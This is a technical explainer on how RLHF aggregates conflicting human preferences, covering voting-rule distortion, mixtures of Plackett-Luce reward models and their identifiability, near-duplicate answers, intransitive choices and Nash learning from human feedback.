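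When the policy is free to move any distance from its starting model, RLHF's distortion lies between roughly k and k²/4 for large k. A voting rule called maximal lotteries has a distortion of k/2. It chooses answers at random, with probabilities set so that no rival answer is preferred to its choice more than half the time. In the 60/40 example it always chooses A, and in the three-way cycle it chooses each answer with probability one third. Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to policies that must stay near a starting model, and has the same distortion.

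With that restriction, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with k. Suppose k is 10 and two people in 10,000 give answer B a utility of 1 and answers A and C a utility of 0. Everyone else gives C a utility of 1, A 0.1 and B 0. B beats C in about 2.5 of every 10,000 comparisons, and A beats C in about 2.2. If almost all the comparisons involve C, the fitted reward ranks B above A. If the starting model also almost never writes C, training moves the policy mostly towards B, although A's average utility is about 500 times higher.

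This happens only if C makes up more than 99.99% of the answers in the comparisons but hardly ever appears in the policy's own answers. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how large the distortion can be when the comparisons come from the starting model. They add that public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena fit the same Bradley-Terry model to votes from people with different needs, so the ranking of AI models can depend on which models users compare.

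### Voting rules or averages?

The win rates alone aren't enough to determine whether A or B is the better choice in the 60/40 example. Suppose each person gets a utility of 1 from their favourite and 0 from their last choice. A's average utility is then 0.6. If the majority give B a utility of u, B's average is 0.6u + 0.4, which is higher than A's when u is above one third. If u is one half and the minority also give their middle choice a utility of one half, each option's average utility equals its average win rate.

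One argument for the Borda count is that it takes into account that 40% of annotators put A last and nobody puts B last, which a majority vote between A and B ignores. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, though critics object that it also favours bland answers over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) stresses that every way of fitting preferences amounts to some collective decision rule, so a developer cannot avoid choosing one.

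Halpern and colleagues report that many projects take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward, which changes the voting rule from the Borda count to the Copeland rule. Developers sometimes do this without mentioning it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency when a single person labels each pair. The majority for each pair is then that one person, who may disagree with most other people.

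The explicit alternatives have drawbacks too. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, consider Nash learning pessimistic because it prepares for the strongest possible rival. Their method repeatedly replaces an answer with one that people tend to prefer to it. They prove that when a single reward nearly fits people's preferences, both methods stay close to RLHF with a reward based on average preference. Rawat notes that some of the work connecting RLHF to explicit voting rules is still in preprint. Ge and colleagues say their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods.

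How to combine annotators' labels also depends on why they disagree. Micha (2025), in a short paper also called *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, contrasts two cases. If annotators are all estimating the same truth with some error, pooling their labels is a sensible way to find it. If they have different values, there is no single truth to estimate, and the developer has to decide how to weigh those values. Disagreement about whether C misstates the law is of the first kind, while disagreement about how much its warmth should count is closer to the second.

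A developer can get some evidence of why annotators disagree by showing them the same pair again later. Random errors would make many of them switch sides, while stable differences in values would lead most to repeat their choice. Repeated choices show that the annotators are not interchangeable, and that the developer might do better to learn a separate reward for each group. They don't prove that the difference is one of values, since an annotator who misunderstands the law will make the same mistake twice.

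## How can several rewards be learned from mixed rankings?

A developer who finds stable disagreements among annotators may want to learn a separate reward for each group, often without knowing which annotators belong to which group. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues studied this problem in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021), using a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. People can reasonably disagree about which shelf it should choose. The middle shelf is for fruit but is so full that the robot might knock something off. The top shelf has some room but holds cooked meals, and the bottom shelf has plenty of room but holds toys.

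Suppose half the people rank the shelves top, middle, bottom, and the other half rank them bottom, middle, top. Each shelf then wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, so a single Bradley-Terry reward gives all three the same score. The robot therefore has no reason to avoid the middle shelf, where it would knock over the fruit, even though nobody ranks that shelf first.

A multimodal reward is a set of distinct reward functions, each with a weight, that together produce one pool of judgements. The term comes from statistics, where a mode is a peak in a distribution. Elsewhere, "multimodal" usually refers to images, video and sound. Bıyık also uses "data modalities" for different kinds of human feedback, such as demonstrations and comparisons.

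Myers and colleagues infer the groups from the rankings alone, rather than fitting a separate reward to each person's judgements. They argue that separate fitting leaves little data for each reward, and that one person can have several modes. For example, a driver who is usually timid may drive aggressively when in a hurry.

### A mixture of Plackett-Luce models

In this method, each ranking comes from one of several hidden groups. Each group has its own reward, ranks options according to the Plackett-Luce model, and supplies a share α of the rankings. With two groups,

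P(ranking) = α₁ × P₁(ranking) + α₂ × P₂(ranking)

Suppose 60% of the rankings of the tenant's answers come from a group whose worths for A, B and C are 12, 3 and 1, and 40% from a group whose worths are 1, 12 and 3. The first group gives the ranking A, B, C 56.3% of the time and the second 5.0% of the time, so about 36% of all rankings have this order. Someone who gives this ranking has a 94% chance of belonging to the first group. A single comparison can reveal much less. Both groups usually prefer B to C, so a choice of B over C lowers the chance that someone belongs to the first group only from 60% to 58%.

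For the robot, each group's reward is a weighted sum of features such as the shelf, the speed of the movement, the grip on the banana and whether anything fell. To learn these weights and the groups' shares, the method starts with a prior, which is how plausible each combination is before any data, and multiplies it by the probability of every observed ranking. The result, called the posterior, has no simple formula, so the researchers drew samples from it with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. The algorithm repeatedly proposes a small random change, accepts it if the posterior rises, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. A single run can stay near one peak of the posterior and miss the others, so they used 100 parallel runs and kept only the last state of each.

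The method then chooses the set of options whose ranking is expected to give the most information about the weights and shares. A set that sharply divides the groups isn't always the best choice. If the developer already knows both rewards and both shares, the answer shows only which group happened to respond, and the next ranking may come from the other group. With 1,000 possible robot movements, there are more than 10¹⁵ sets of six to ask about, so the program searches by swapping one movement at a time. Choosing the best question at each step doesn't guarantee a nearly optimal sequence.

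### Why pairs are not enough

Pairwise comparisons can fail to reveal the groups even when every annotator is perfectly consistent and the data are unlimited. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two different populations that rank four answers.

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Half the annotators | A, B, C, D | A, B, D, C |
| The other half | B, A, D, C | B, A, C, D |

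In both populations, A beats B half the time, C beats D half the time, and A and B always beat C and D. Rankings of three answers also match. For example, half of each population ranks A, C, D in that order, and the other half ranks them A, D, C. The populations differ in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, which shows up only when the same person ranks all four. If an assistant has learned that a user prefers A to B and now has to choose between C and D, it should choose C in the first population and D in the second.

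This is Peter Fishburn's 1998 example of two random utility models that predict the same choices. An economist who sees only which option people choose from each menu cannot distinguish the populations, even with a menu of all four options, where half of each population chooses A and half chooses B. McFadden and Richter's condition can show that some mixture of consistent rankings fits the data, but it cannot identify which one.

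*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) credits Fishburn with showing this problem and lists assumptions that remove it. One is single crossing, which applies when the options lie on a scale and people differ in how high on it their tastes are. Suppose B is longer than A, D is longer than C, and annotators differ only in how much they like length. Then the people who choose B over A must be the same people who choose D over C, so the data point to the first population. If annotators instead differ in how much they like warmth, and B is warmer than A but C is warmer than D, the same data point to the second. The answer depends on the assumption, and we cannot tell from the choices which assumption is right.

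Assumptions of this kind have to exclude many rankings. *The limits of identification in discrete choice* (Turansick, 2025) shows that the share of all possible rankings that an identified model can allow falls rapidly to zero as the number of options grows. Some identified models still allow strong disagreement. For example, one allows only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, which produce a majority cycle when they are equally common. The share of people with each ranking equals the share who choose its top option from all three.

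### How long do the rankings need to be?

Longer rankings help because they show which preferences go together. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) proved that with k groups and rankings of at most 2k − 1 options, some different mixtures produce exactly the same data.

Three answers are therefore too few when there are two groups. Suppose B and C are equally good in every group, and the groups differ only in how often they rank A first. The following two mixtures are an example of the proof's construction.

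| Mixture | Group's share | A first | A second | A last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 40% | 34.3% | 25.7% |
| | 30% | 80% | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| | **Overall** | 52% | 29.3% | 18.7% |
| Two | 20% | 20% | 26.7% | 53.3% |
| | 80% | 60% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| | **Overall** | 52% | 29.3% | 18.7% |

Since B and C are tied, each of the six rankings has the same frequency in both mixtures. Yet only the second mixture includes a group that usually puts A last, and a fifth of that mixture's rankings come from this group.

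The general proof also ties all the options except one. With m options, m numbers then describe each group, the probabilities that the remaining option finishes first, second and so on. If 2k is greater than m, then for any 2k different groups of this kind, some weighted sum of their lists must be zero, with some weights positive and others negative. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two mixtures that produce the same rankings. Zhao and colleagues showed how to choose the groups and weights so that each mixture has k groups.

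Their second result is that almost all mixtures are identifiable if there are at least six options and

k ≤ ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!

Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ! means factorial, so 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24.

| Options in each ranking | Some mixtures indistinguishable from | Almost all mixtures identifiable up to |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 groups | 2 groups |
| 8 | 5 groups | 6 groups |
| 10 | 6 groups | 24 groups |

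With eight options, both results apply to mixtures of five or six groups. The results don't conflict, because the exceptions need a precise coincidence, such as exact ties between seven of the eight options in every group. Rewards drawn at random from a continuous range will almost certainly not be one of these exceptions, just as two lines drawn at random in a plane will almost certainly cross even though parallel lines exist. With six options, neither result applies to mixtures of three groups. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that such mixtures are always identifiable, and they proved this for two groups when there are at least four options.

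They also warn about an earlier study that found four voting blocs in Irish election data with five candidates. With only five candidates, four blocs are too many for the mixture to always be identifiable, and the second result doesn't apply because it requires more candidates. A different set of blocs might therefore fit the votes equally well. The researchers who found the published blocs would need to check for alternatives, though those blocs may still be right.

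Annotators don't always need to rank every option. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, proved that two groups are identifiable if people name their top three in order, or if the data combine people's top two with pairwise comparisons. Choices from menus of two, three and four options are also enough. The top two alone are not enough, and neither are pairwise comparisons combined with people's favourites from the full list.

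Fishburn's example doesn't contradict this, even though his two populations agree on every top two and every pair, because each of his annotators always gives the same ranking, whereas every Plackett-Luce ranking has some noise. Suppose one group in the first population has worths of 4,000, 1,000, 4 and 1 for A, B, C and D, and the other has the same worths with A and B swapped and C and D swapped. The second population has the same worths as the first, except that C and D are swapped in each group. C then beats A about once in 1,000 comparisons in the first population and twice in the second, so telling the populations apart would take thousands of comparisons. In full rankings, 68% of people in the first population either rank A above B and C above D or reverse both pairs, compared with 32% in the second. A few dozen rankings would usually be enough to see that difference.

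Even in an identifiable mixture, a group may have large reward gaps only because it answers more consistently than the others. Averaging the groups' rewards would then give that group extra influence just for being consistent.

### Tests with a lander and a robot arm

Myers and colleagues asked for rankings of six options, the fewest for which the second result covers two groups. They first simulated 100 pairs of experts with different rewards. After 15 rankings, a two-reward model's estimates had moved closer to the true rewards, while a single-reward model's typical error had hardly changed.

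They then ran two online studies to compare questions chosen by information gain with random questions. In the first, 24 participants ranked clips of a simulated lunar lander. Before each ranking, the software told them either to prefer a soft landing (60% of the time) or to prefer staying in the air as long as possible (40%). The learning program didn't receive these instructions. With selected questions, it needed nine or ten rankings to predict new rankings as well as it did after 15 random ones, or about 35% fewer.

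The second study used recordings of a real robot arm putting the banana on the shelves. The 26 participants worked in pairs, and one partner answered 60% of the questions on average. Here the saving was about 10%. Both ways of choosing questions reached similar accuracy in the end, though the selected questions led to faster learning early on.

These reductions come from choosing better questions, not from learning two rewards instead of one. In the lander study, the researchers told people what to prefer, so it tested the separation of two assigned tasks. Only the banana study involved participants' own disagreements, and it measured how well the model predicted rankings, not whether the robot then chose the right shelf for each person.

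### Finding groups in rankings of text

Li and colleagues applied mixtures of Plackett-Luce models to language models. Their method, MoPLEx, gives each group its own adapter, a small set of extra weights for a shared language model, and defines the group's rewards by the DPO formula. It fits the groups by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first calculates the probability that each ranking came from each group. In the earlier example, the ranking A, B, C would count as 94% from the first group and 6% from the second. The second step sets each group's share to the average of its probabilities across the rankings and trains its adapter on all the rankings, weighted by those probabilities.

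The groups become more distinct as the steps repeat, but the process can settle on a poor division. Zhao and Xia note that for most algorithms of this kind, nobody knows whether they would find the true parameters even with unlimited data. Their alternative looks for parameters whose predicted frequencies match the observed ones.

Li and colleagues first tested their approach on artificial answers, each a list of numbers, where each group ranked the answers by a different number in the list. With three or four groups, the approach did little better than random guessing at identifying which group had ranked a pair, even with 100,000 pairs. Longer rankings gave much better results. Pairs are difficult partly because a comparison has only two possible outcomes. With k equally large groups that judge the same kinds of pairs, even someone who knew every reward exactly could assign at most 2/k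 of the comparisons to the right group, or 50% for four groups.

They then used two public datasets. One has rankings of four answers by four criteria (helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions), and they kept only cases where the criteria gave different rankings. The other has pairwise comparisons for 12 demographic profiles. The table shows how often each method assigned a judgement to the right group and how often it predicted the preferred answer in a pair. The competing methods include three mixtures of Bradley-Terry models, called MaxMin-RLHF, MiCRo and EM-DPO.

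| Method | Right criterion | Right answer, criteria | Right profile | Right answer, profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | about 25% | 50% | about 8% | 50% |
| Best single reward | – | 63.3% | – | 57.7% |
| Best Bradley-Terry mixture | 27.2% | 60.6% | 19.6% | 53.2% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 75.0% | 57.1% | 76.4% |

The Bradley-Terry mixtures predicted preferences less well than the best single reward, so splitting the data into the wrong groups can be worse than not splitting it. MoPLEx did much better on both measures. But its 57.1% on the profiles is far above the limit of 2/12, or 17%, that applies when equally large groups judge the same kinds of pairs, so it was probably also using clues in the text, such as topics or phrasing that were more common with some profiles. Those clues may be useful, but they are a different kind of evidence from people's preferences.

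### Answers that nobody ranked

MoPLEx lengthens short rankings by having the original language model write extra answers and placing them all below the answers that annotators ranked. This assumes that the extra answers are worse, which Li and colleagues checked with reward models trained on each of the four criteria. More than 81% of the extra answers scored below the existing ones, and none reached the top two. The assumption was wrong for up to 19% of them, and a stronger language model would presumably write more answers that should rank higher.

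The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, adding at least as many answers as there are groups makes the mixture identifiable. However, the proof uses the probabilities of rankings in which the extra answers can appear anywhere, including at the top. In the data they are always last, because the developer put them there. Suppose the developer adds an answer E to the bottom of every ranking of three answers in Fishburn's example. The two populations still produce the same rankings as each other. Adding answers this way gives no new information about which preferences go together.

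The extra answers may still help in other ways, such as by giving each adapter more examples of poor answers. Without them, accuracy on the four criteria fell from 75.0% to 70.7%, while replacing the mixture with a single reward lowered it to 65.5%. If annotators ranked some of the extra answers themselves, the rankings would contain the missing information, but this would take more human work.

Scoring many answers with many adapters also takes a lot of computation. MoPLEx calculates exact scores for a few answers and estimates the rest from how small changes to the input affect the scores. This reduced computing time and memory by up to a factor of three, with similar accuracy.

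### Using the annotator's identity

A developer who records which annotator made each judgement can link each annotator's short comparisons. In Fishburn's first population, everyone who chooses A over B also chooses C over D, while in the second, everyone who chooses A over B chooses D over C. Two comparisons by the same person are therefore enough to tell these populations apart. Zhao and Xia cite a result by Sewoong Oh and Devavrat Shah that pairwise comparisons can be sufficient under some conditions on the data.

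The simplest way to use annotators' identities is to assume that each annotator always belongs to the same group. Suppose there are two equally large groups, one of which chooses the more detailed answer 80% of the time and the other 20%. After an annotator chooses the more detailed answer once, the odds that they are in the first group are 4 to 1. After three such choices, the odds are 64 to 1. If the three choices were treated as coming from different annotators, the odds for each would be only 4 to 1.

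Another approach gives each annotator a personal set of numbers instead of a group. The reward can then be a shared part plus a personal adjustment:

r(answer, person) = r₀(answer) + v₁(person) × f₁(answer) + v₂(person) × f₂(answer) + …

The features f might represent detail or warmth, and the numbers v measure how much more or less than average this person likes each one. This lets people differ by degrees while everyone's data help to fit the shared part. But the developer has no data to estimate v for someone who has made no comparisons, and so has to start by treating that person as average.

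A model can represent each person's preferences with a latent variable z, a hidden list of numbers. One network reads a few of the person's earlier choices and produces a probability distribution for z. A second network scores answers using the text and z. The developer trains the two together with the Bradley-Terry loss and a penalty for moving the distribution of z too far from a standard starting distribution. The first network can then estimate z for a new user from a few comparisons, without further training. The penalty keeps one or two choices from shifting the estimate too much, but too strong a penalty can hide real differences between people.

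Both personal approaches can learn from shorter judgements than a mixture fitted to anonymous rankings can, but they need several judgements from each person and a record of who gave them. They also assume that a person's preferences stay the same from one judgement to the next. That assumption fails for the timid driver in a hurry, whereas an anonymous mixture can assign each of the driver's rankings to a different mode. A developer could combine the approaches by letting a person's z depend on the situation, but this would require more data.

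A personal reward also copies the person's mistakes, such as missing the legal error in C, whereas a pooled reward can avoid that mistake if most annotators notice the error.

### How many groups, and groups of what?

The developer has to choose the number of groups before fitting either Myers and colleagues' model or MoPLEx. Adding a group never worsens the best possible fit to the training data, so the choice has to be checked against predictions on new rankings. Myers and colleagues simulated five groups and fitted models with one, three, five and seven. The models with five and seven groups predicted best, and only the one-group model was significantly worse. Overestimating the number may therefore do less harm than using a single reward. But five groups aren't guaranteed to be identifiable from rankings of six options, so a model may predict well without having found the right groups.

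There may also be no right number of groups. If annotators' ideal answer lengths are spread evenly from 50 words to 500, a model with two groups will split them into those who prefer short answers and those who prefer long ones, and a model with four will divide the same range more finely. With more data, the developer can justify more groups, although no real boundary separates them.

The fitted model describes groups of rankings, which corresponded to people in the banana study, tasks in the lander study, and criteria in one of MoPLEx's tests. Suppose a model of the tenant's answers finds one group that rewards legal accuracy and another that rewards warmth. If the groups are two kinds of people, the developer might give them different answers. If they are two tasks, such as legal advice and emotional support, the assistant should do whichever the user asks for. But if the annotators were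 applying two criteria that everyone cares about, each user should get an answer that is both accurate and warm. Giving some users accuracy and others warmth would make the assistant worse for all of them.

The developer can test whether the groups reflect differences between people by asking the same annotators to judge several tasks under different instructions. They probably do if each annotator's rankings stay in one group throughout, and probably don't if everyone's rankings move between groups when the task or instructions change. Even groups that reflect differences between people may not match the labels a developer gives them. Li and colleagues warn that their method could learn spurious links between preferences and demographic groups, so that an assistant might assume a user wants a certain kind of answer because of the user's age or race.

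## What if choices depend on the options or run in circles?

If each answer has a single score, choices should be transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should usually beat C. Luce's rule adds that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. A population made up of several groups can break both rules, but modeling it with a mixture of rewards still requires assuming that each group obeys them.

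### Red buses and decoys

Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then paints half its buses blue, and nobody cares about the colour. Luce's rule gives all three options the same worth, so it predicts that a third of commuters will choose each. But half would still drive, and a quarter would take each colour of bus. The odds of driving over taking a red bus would rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates independence from irrelevant alternatives.

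The mistake lies in giving each option its own independent noise. A commuter who feels like taking a bus today feels that way about both colours. Economists often handle this with a nested logit model, in which similar options share part of their noise. For the buses it gives

P(drive) = 1 / (1 + 2^λ)

where λ is 1 if the noise on the two buses is independent and approaches 0 as the buses become interchangeable. The predicted share of drivers is 33% when λ is 1, 41% when it is 0.5, and close to 50% when it is near 0.

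Shared noise cannot explain decoy effects. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto asked students to choose between products such as a cheaper beer and a better one. They then added a decoy, a third product that was clearly worse than one of the two but not the other. A larger share of students then chose the product that was clearly better than the decoy. In a later experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, 36% of people chose a good pen over $6 in cash. When a second, less attractive pen was available, 46% chose the good one.

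No random utility model, whatever its noise, allows an extra option to raise the good pen's share. Anyone for whom the good pen has the highest utility of three options would also choose it from two. But Simonson and Tversky had only about 100 people in each group, so chance alone could produce a gap of ten points.

The replication record is mixed. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found decoy effects when numbers described every feature of a product, but usually not when people saw a photograph or tasted a drink. That same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn got a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect occurs only when people notice that the decoy is worse and don't already have a strong preference. Answers to the tenant rarely come with numerical ratings, so decoys may matter less there than in shopping experiments.

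### Near-duplicate answers

In reward learning, answers that say the same thing in different words are like the identical buses. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) showed how such answers can reverse a fitted reward's ranking of answers.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a letter the tenant can send and 40% prefer a warm reply. If the developer shows one of each, the letter's fitted reward is higher by ln(60/40), or 0.41. If the developer instead asks annotators to pick the best of two wordings of the letter and one warm reply, the letter's supporters split evenly between the wordings, so the three answers get 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices. Under Luce's rule, the warm reply's fitted reward is then higher than that of each letter by ln(40/30), or 0.29.

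The distortion grows as the starting model gets better at writing what most people want. Let q be the share of letters among its answers, and let each menu contain n answers. Xu and colleagues' analysis implies that the letter gets the higher reward only if the share of annotators who prefer letters exceeds

(q − qⁿ) / (1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ)

This threshold is always 50% with pairs, but it is 66% with menus of four and a model that writes letters 80% of the time, so a 60% majority loses there.

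They also tested the effect on a real reward model, with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 supplied concise answers and GPT-4 supplied more informative ones. GPT-4 also stood in for the annotators, choosing an informative answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each menu had one concise answer and three informative ones, accuracy fell below 50%. The experiment used a single question and no human judges, but the arithmetic would be the same for people. Three informative answers split 70% of the choices, so each gets about 23%, while the concise one gets 30%.

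Xu and colleagues suggest that turning each choice into several pairwise comparisons might help, but the simplest version, which counts the chosen answer as beating each of the others, doesn't. In the tenant's case, each wording of the letter would beat the warm reply 30 times for every 40 times it lost. Complete rankings help because the letter's supporters would put both wordings above the warm reply. Image services that record only which picture a user picks from a set are more prone to this problem, especially if several pictures look alike.

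Some training methods have a similar problem even with pairs. They treat the policy's own probabilities as the worths in Luce's rule. If 60% of annotators prefer the letter to the warm reply, these methods train the policy to make each wording of the letter 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the warm reply. With 10 possible letters and 100 possible warm replies, the policy writes a letter only 15/115, or 13%, of the time. Since there are more ways to word a long answer than a short one, Xu and colleagues expect these methods to favour long answers. DPO avoids this when it uses pairs, because it measures how far each probability has moved from the starting model's.

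### Do individuals choose in circles?

The best-known evidence of intransitive choices by individuals comes from an experiment Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles whose chances of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while their prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Participants saw each chance as a shaded part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours but the better chance when comparing the first and last gambles, so that their choices would run in a circle.

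Tversky tested 18 students and kept the eight whose first answers suggested this pattern. Each of them then judged every pair 20 times, and he reported that most made circular choices.

Later analyses found much weaker evidence that preferences run in circles. Someone with no preference between two gambles still has about a 50% chance of picking one or the other at least 12 times out of 20, so several small majorities can form a circle by chance. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data with a more suitable statistical test and found a clear circle in only one of the eight students. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober repeated the experiment with 18 people and also examined earlier data. Nearly all the results fitted a model in which a person always has a consistent ranking, but that ranking varies from moment to moment.

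That model can fit the choices of someone with circular preferences. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but slips often enough to make each of those choices only 60% of the time. The three frequencies add up to 1.8, which is within the model's limit of 2, so the choices would still count as consistent with transitive preferences. The reanalyses therefore show that Tversky's evidence was weak, but they don't prove that individuals are always transitive.

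Circular choices are easier to explain when people compare options on several features. Colaço Carr and colleagues cite Kenneth May's 1954 observation about choosing whichever option is better on two of three features. Suppose three robot movements rank as follows.

| Movement | Position | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Y | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Z | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

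X beats Y on position and speed, Y beats Z on position and stability, and Z beats X on speed and stability. A person who always prefers the option that wins on more criteria will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Pooled judgements, such as majority votes, can also run in circles even when every individual's preferences are transitive, so the case for abandoning scores doesn't depend on Tversky's result.

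### The second-largest slice

In 1993 the economist Amartya Sen argued that choices can violate the consistency axioms and still make sense. One of his examples is a guest who wants as much cake as possible but thinks it rude to take the largest slice. With slices of 100, 120 and 140 grams, the guest chooses as follows.

| Slices on the plate | Guest takes |
|---|---|
| 100 g, 120 g | 100 g |
| 100 g, 140 g | 100 g |
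| 120 g, 140 g | 120 g |
| 100 g, 120 g, 140 g | 120 g |

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, give a simpler form of the weak axiom for someone who picks one option from each menu. If they choose an option from a menu, they must still choose it when other options are removed. The guest violates this axiom by taking the 120-gram slice from the full plate but not when the only other slice is the 100-gram one.

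A developer who offered the guest only pairs would see no violation. The three pairwise choices fit a simple preference for smaller slices, so a system trained on them would always serve the smallest one, even though the guest wants more cake.

Sen argued more broadly that choices are not statements, so two choices cannot contradict each other in the way that "it is raining" and "it isn't raining" do. Whether they conflict depends on what the person is trying to do. A menu can also give the chooser information. In another of his examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but leaves when offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Similarly, an annotator comparing the tenant's answers might notice the legal mistake in C when it appears beside B, which explains the law correctly, but miss it beside A.

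One reply to Sen is that the options need better descriptions. Taking the 120-gram slice is rude when it is the largest and polite when a larger one remains. If those count as two different options, the guest never reverses a preference and the axioms hold.

But anyone can use this defence. The fruit shopper who contradicted themselves over apples and pears could say that apples in week 1 and apples in week 2 are different goods. If no option appears on more than one menu, no two choices can conflict and the axioms rule out nothing. In 1991 the philosopher John Broome proposed counting two descriptions as different options only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. A difference in politeness would meet this test, but a difference in the colour of a bus might not. This rule lets the axioms still exclude some choices, but it supports Sen's view that a record of choices cannot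 show on its own whether someone is consistent.

Redescription also creates comparisons that nobody can observe. A 120-gram slice cannot be both the largest and the second-largest on one plate, so the guest can never choose between the two versions. In reward learning, a developer could let the reward depend on the other answers shown, but the trained assistant usually sends a single answer, with no others to compare it with.

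Rubinstein and Salant prefer to look for the procedure behind the choices. Someone might first rule out every hotel that has fewer stars and a higher price than another, then choose among the rest by a more complicated rule. This procedure can violate the axiom, but it makes a testable prediction. If adding a hotel to the list makes the person switch from their old choice to a third hotel, they should never pick the old choice when the added hotel is available. The cake guest fails this test. They switch from the 100-gram slice to the 120-gram one when a 140-gram slice is added, yet they take 100 grams when only 100 and 140 are on the plate. A different rule, taking the second-largest slice, fits all four of the guest's choices.

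### Predicting each pair directly

A general preference model predicts the probability that one answer beats another without first giving each a score. It only has to satisfy

P(A beats B) = 1 − P(B beats A)

Every reward function yields a model of this kind, but many such models don't correspond to any reward function. Because the model learns a separate win rate for each pair, with unlimited data its predictions shouldn't depend on how often the developer asks about each pair, whereas those of a poorly fitting Bradley-Terry model would.

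The obvious way to build such a model is to have a language model read both answers and predict the winner. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, note that the prediction can change with the order of the answers, and that comparing many answers is slow. A reward model can score 1,000 answers in 1,000 runs, while comparing every pair of them takes 499,500.

They instead give each answer a short list of numbers. In the simplest version, A has the numbers a₁ and a₂, B has b₁ and b₂, and

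log-odds that A beats B = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping the answers reverses the sign, as it should. If the second number is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If A, B and C sit at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, the log-odds are 0.87 for A over B, B over C and C over A, so each is chosen over the next 70% of the time. Longer lists of numbers can represent any pattern of pairwise log-odds.

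Zhang and colleagues built four datasets with circular preferences by changing which criterion decided each comparison. Their model predicted every test pair correctly, while Bradley-Terry models got 50% to 63% right. A model that gives each option a single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a circle of three right, so the result shows that the new model can represent circular preferences but doesn't measure how often people have them. On RewardBench, the new model raised the average from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter language model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

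The researchers then trained policies with both kinds of model and had GPT-4-turbo judge the results. The policy trained with the general model had the higher win rate in all 12 comparisons, but after a correction for length, it had the lower win rate in 10 of them. In one case its answers were 65% longer. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from longer answers.

General preference models don't assume transitivity, but they still assume that a choice between two answers doesn't depend on the other options. They predict the same probability that an annotator prefers A to C, whatever other answers the annotator has seen, so they cannot represent a decoy effect or the cake guest's full set of choices.

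### A policy that no other policy beats

Without scores, a developer cannot train a policy to get the highest average score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed looking for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons with every other policy:

π* = the policy with the highest worst-case win rate

Some methods treat learning from these choices as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the preferred answer. When both use the policy π*, neither can gain by switching to another, so the game is at a Nash equilibrium. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls π* a "von Neumann winner".

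Suppose annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 65% of the time and C to A 55% of the time. Each row of the table gives an answer's win rates.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Share under π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 45% | 57.5% | 37.5% |
| B | 30% | – | 65% | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| C | 55% | 35% | – | 45% | 50% |

A reward fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would rank A first, but a policy that always gives A loses to one that always gives C. The policy π* wins exactly half its comparisons against each of A, B and C. It gives C most often, although C has the lowest average win rate. Each answer's share is proportional to how lopsided comparisons between the other two are, because C's wins against A must offset B's losses to A, and A's wins against B must offset C's losses to B.

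Adding a near-duplicate here doesn't change the other options' shares. If C has two wordings, they split its 50%. This holds exactly only without a KL penalty. In practice, Munos and colleagues apply this penalty to both policies for moving away from the starting model, and they prove that the game then has exactly one equilibrium.

Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a reward. If each new policy is trained only to beat the last one, the sequence can cycle from A to C to B and back to A. Averaging all the past policies often solves this, but storing many large language models takes a lot of memory. Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, an algorithm that trains the policy against a blend of itself and the starting model. They prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium in a simple setting with a separate probability for each answer.

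Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries, with a large language model as the judge. The best version beat an ordinary RLHF policy 59.8% of the time, but another setting of the same algorithm won only 28% of the time. They say the experiment was not meant to show that either approach is superior, since the two used different learned models.

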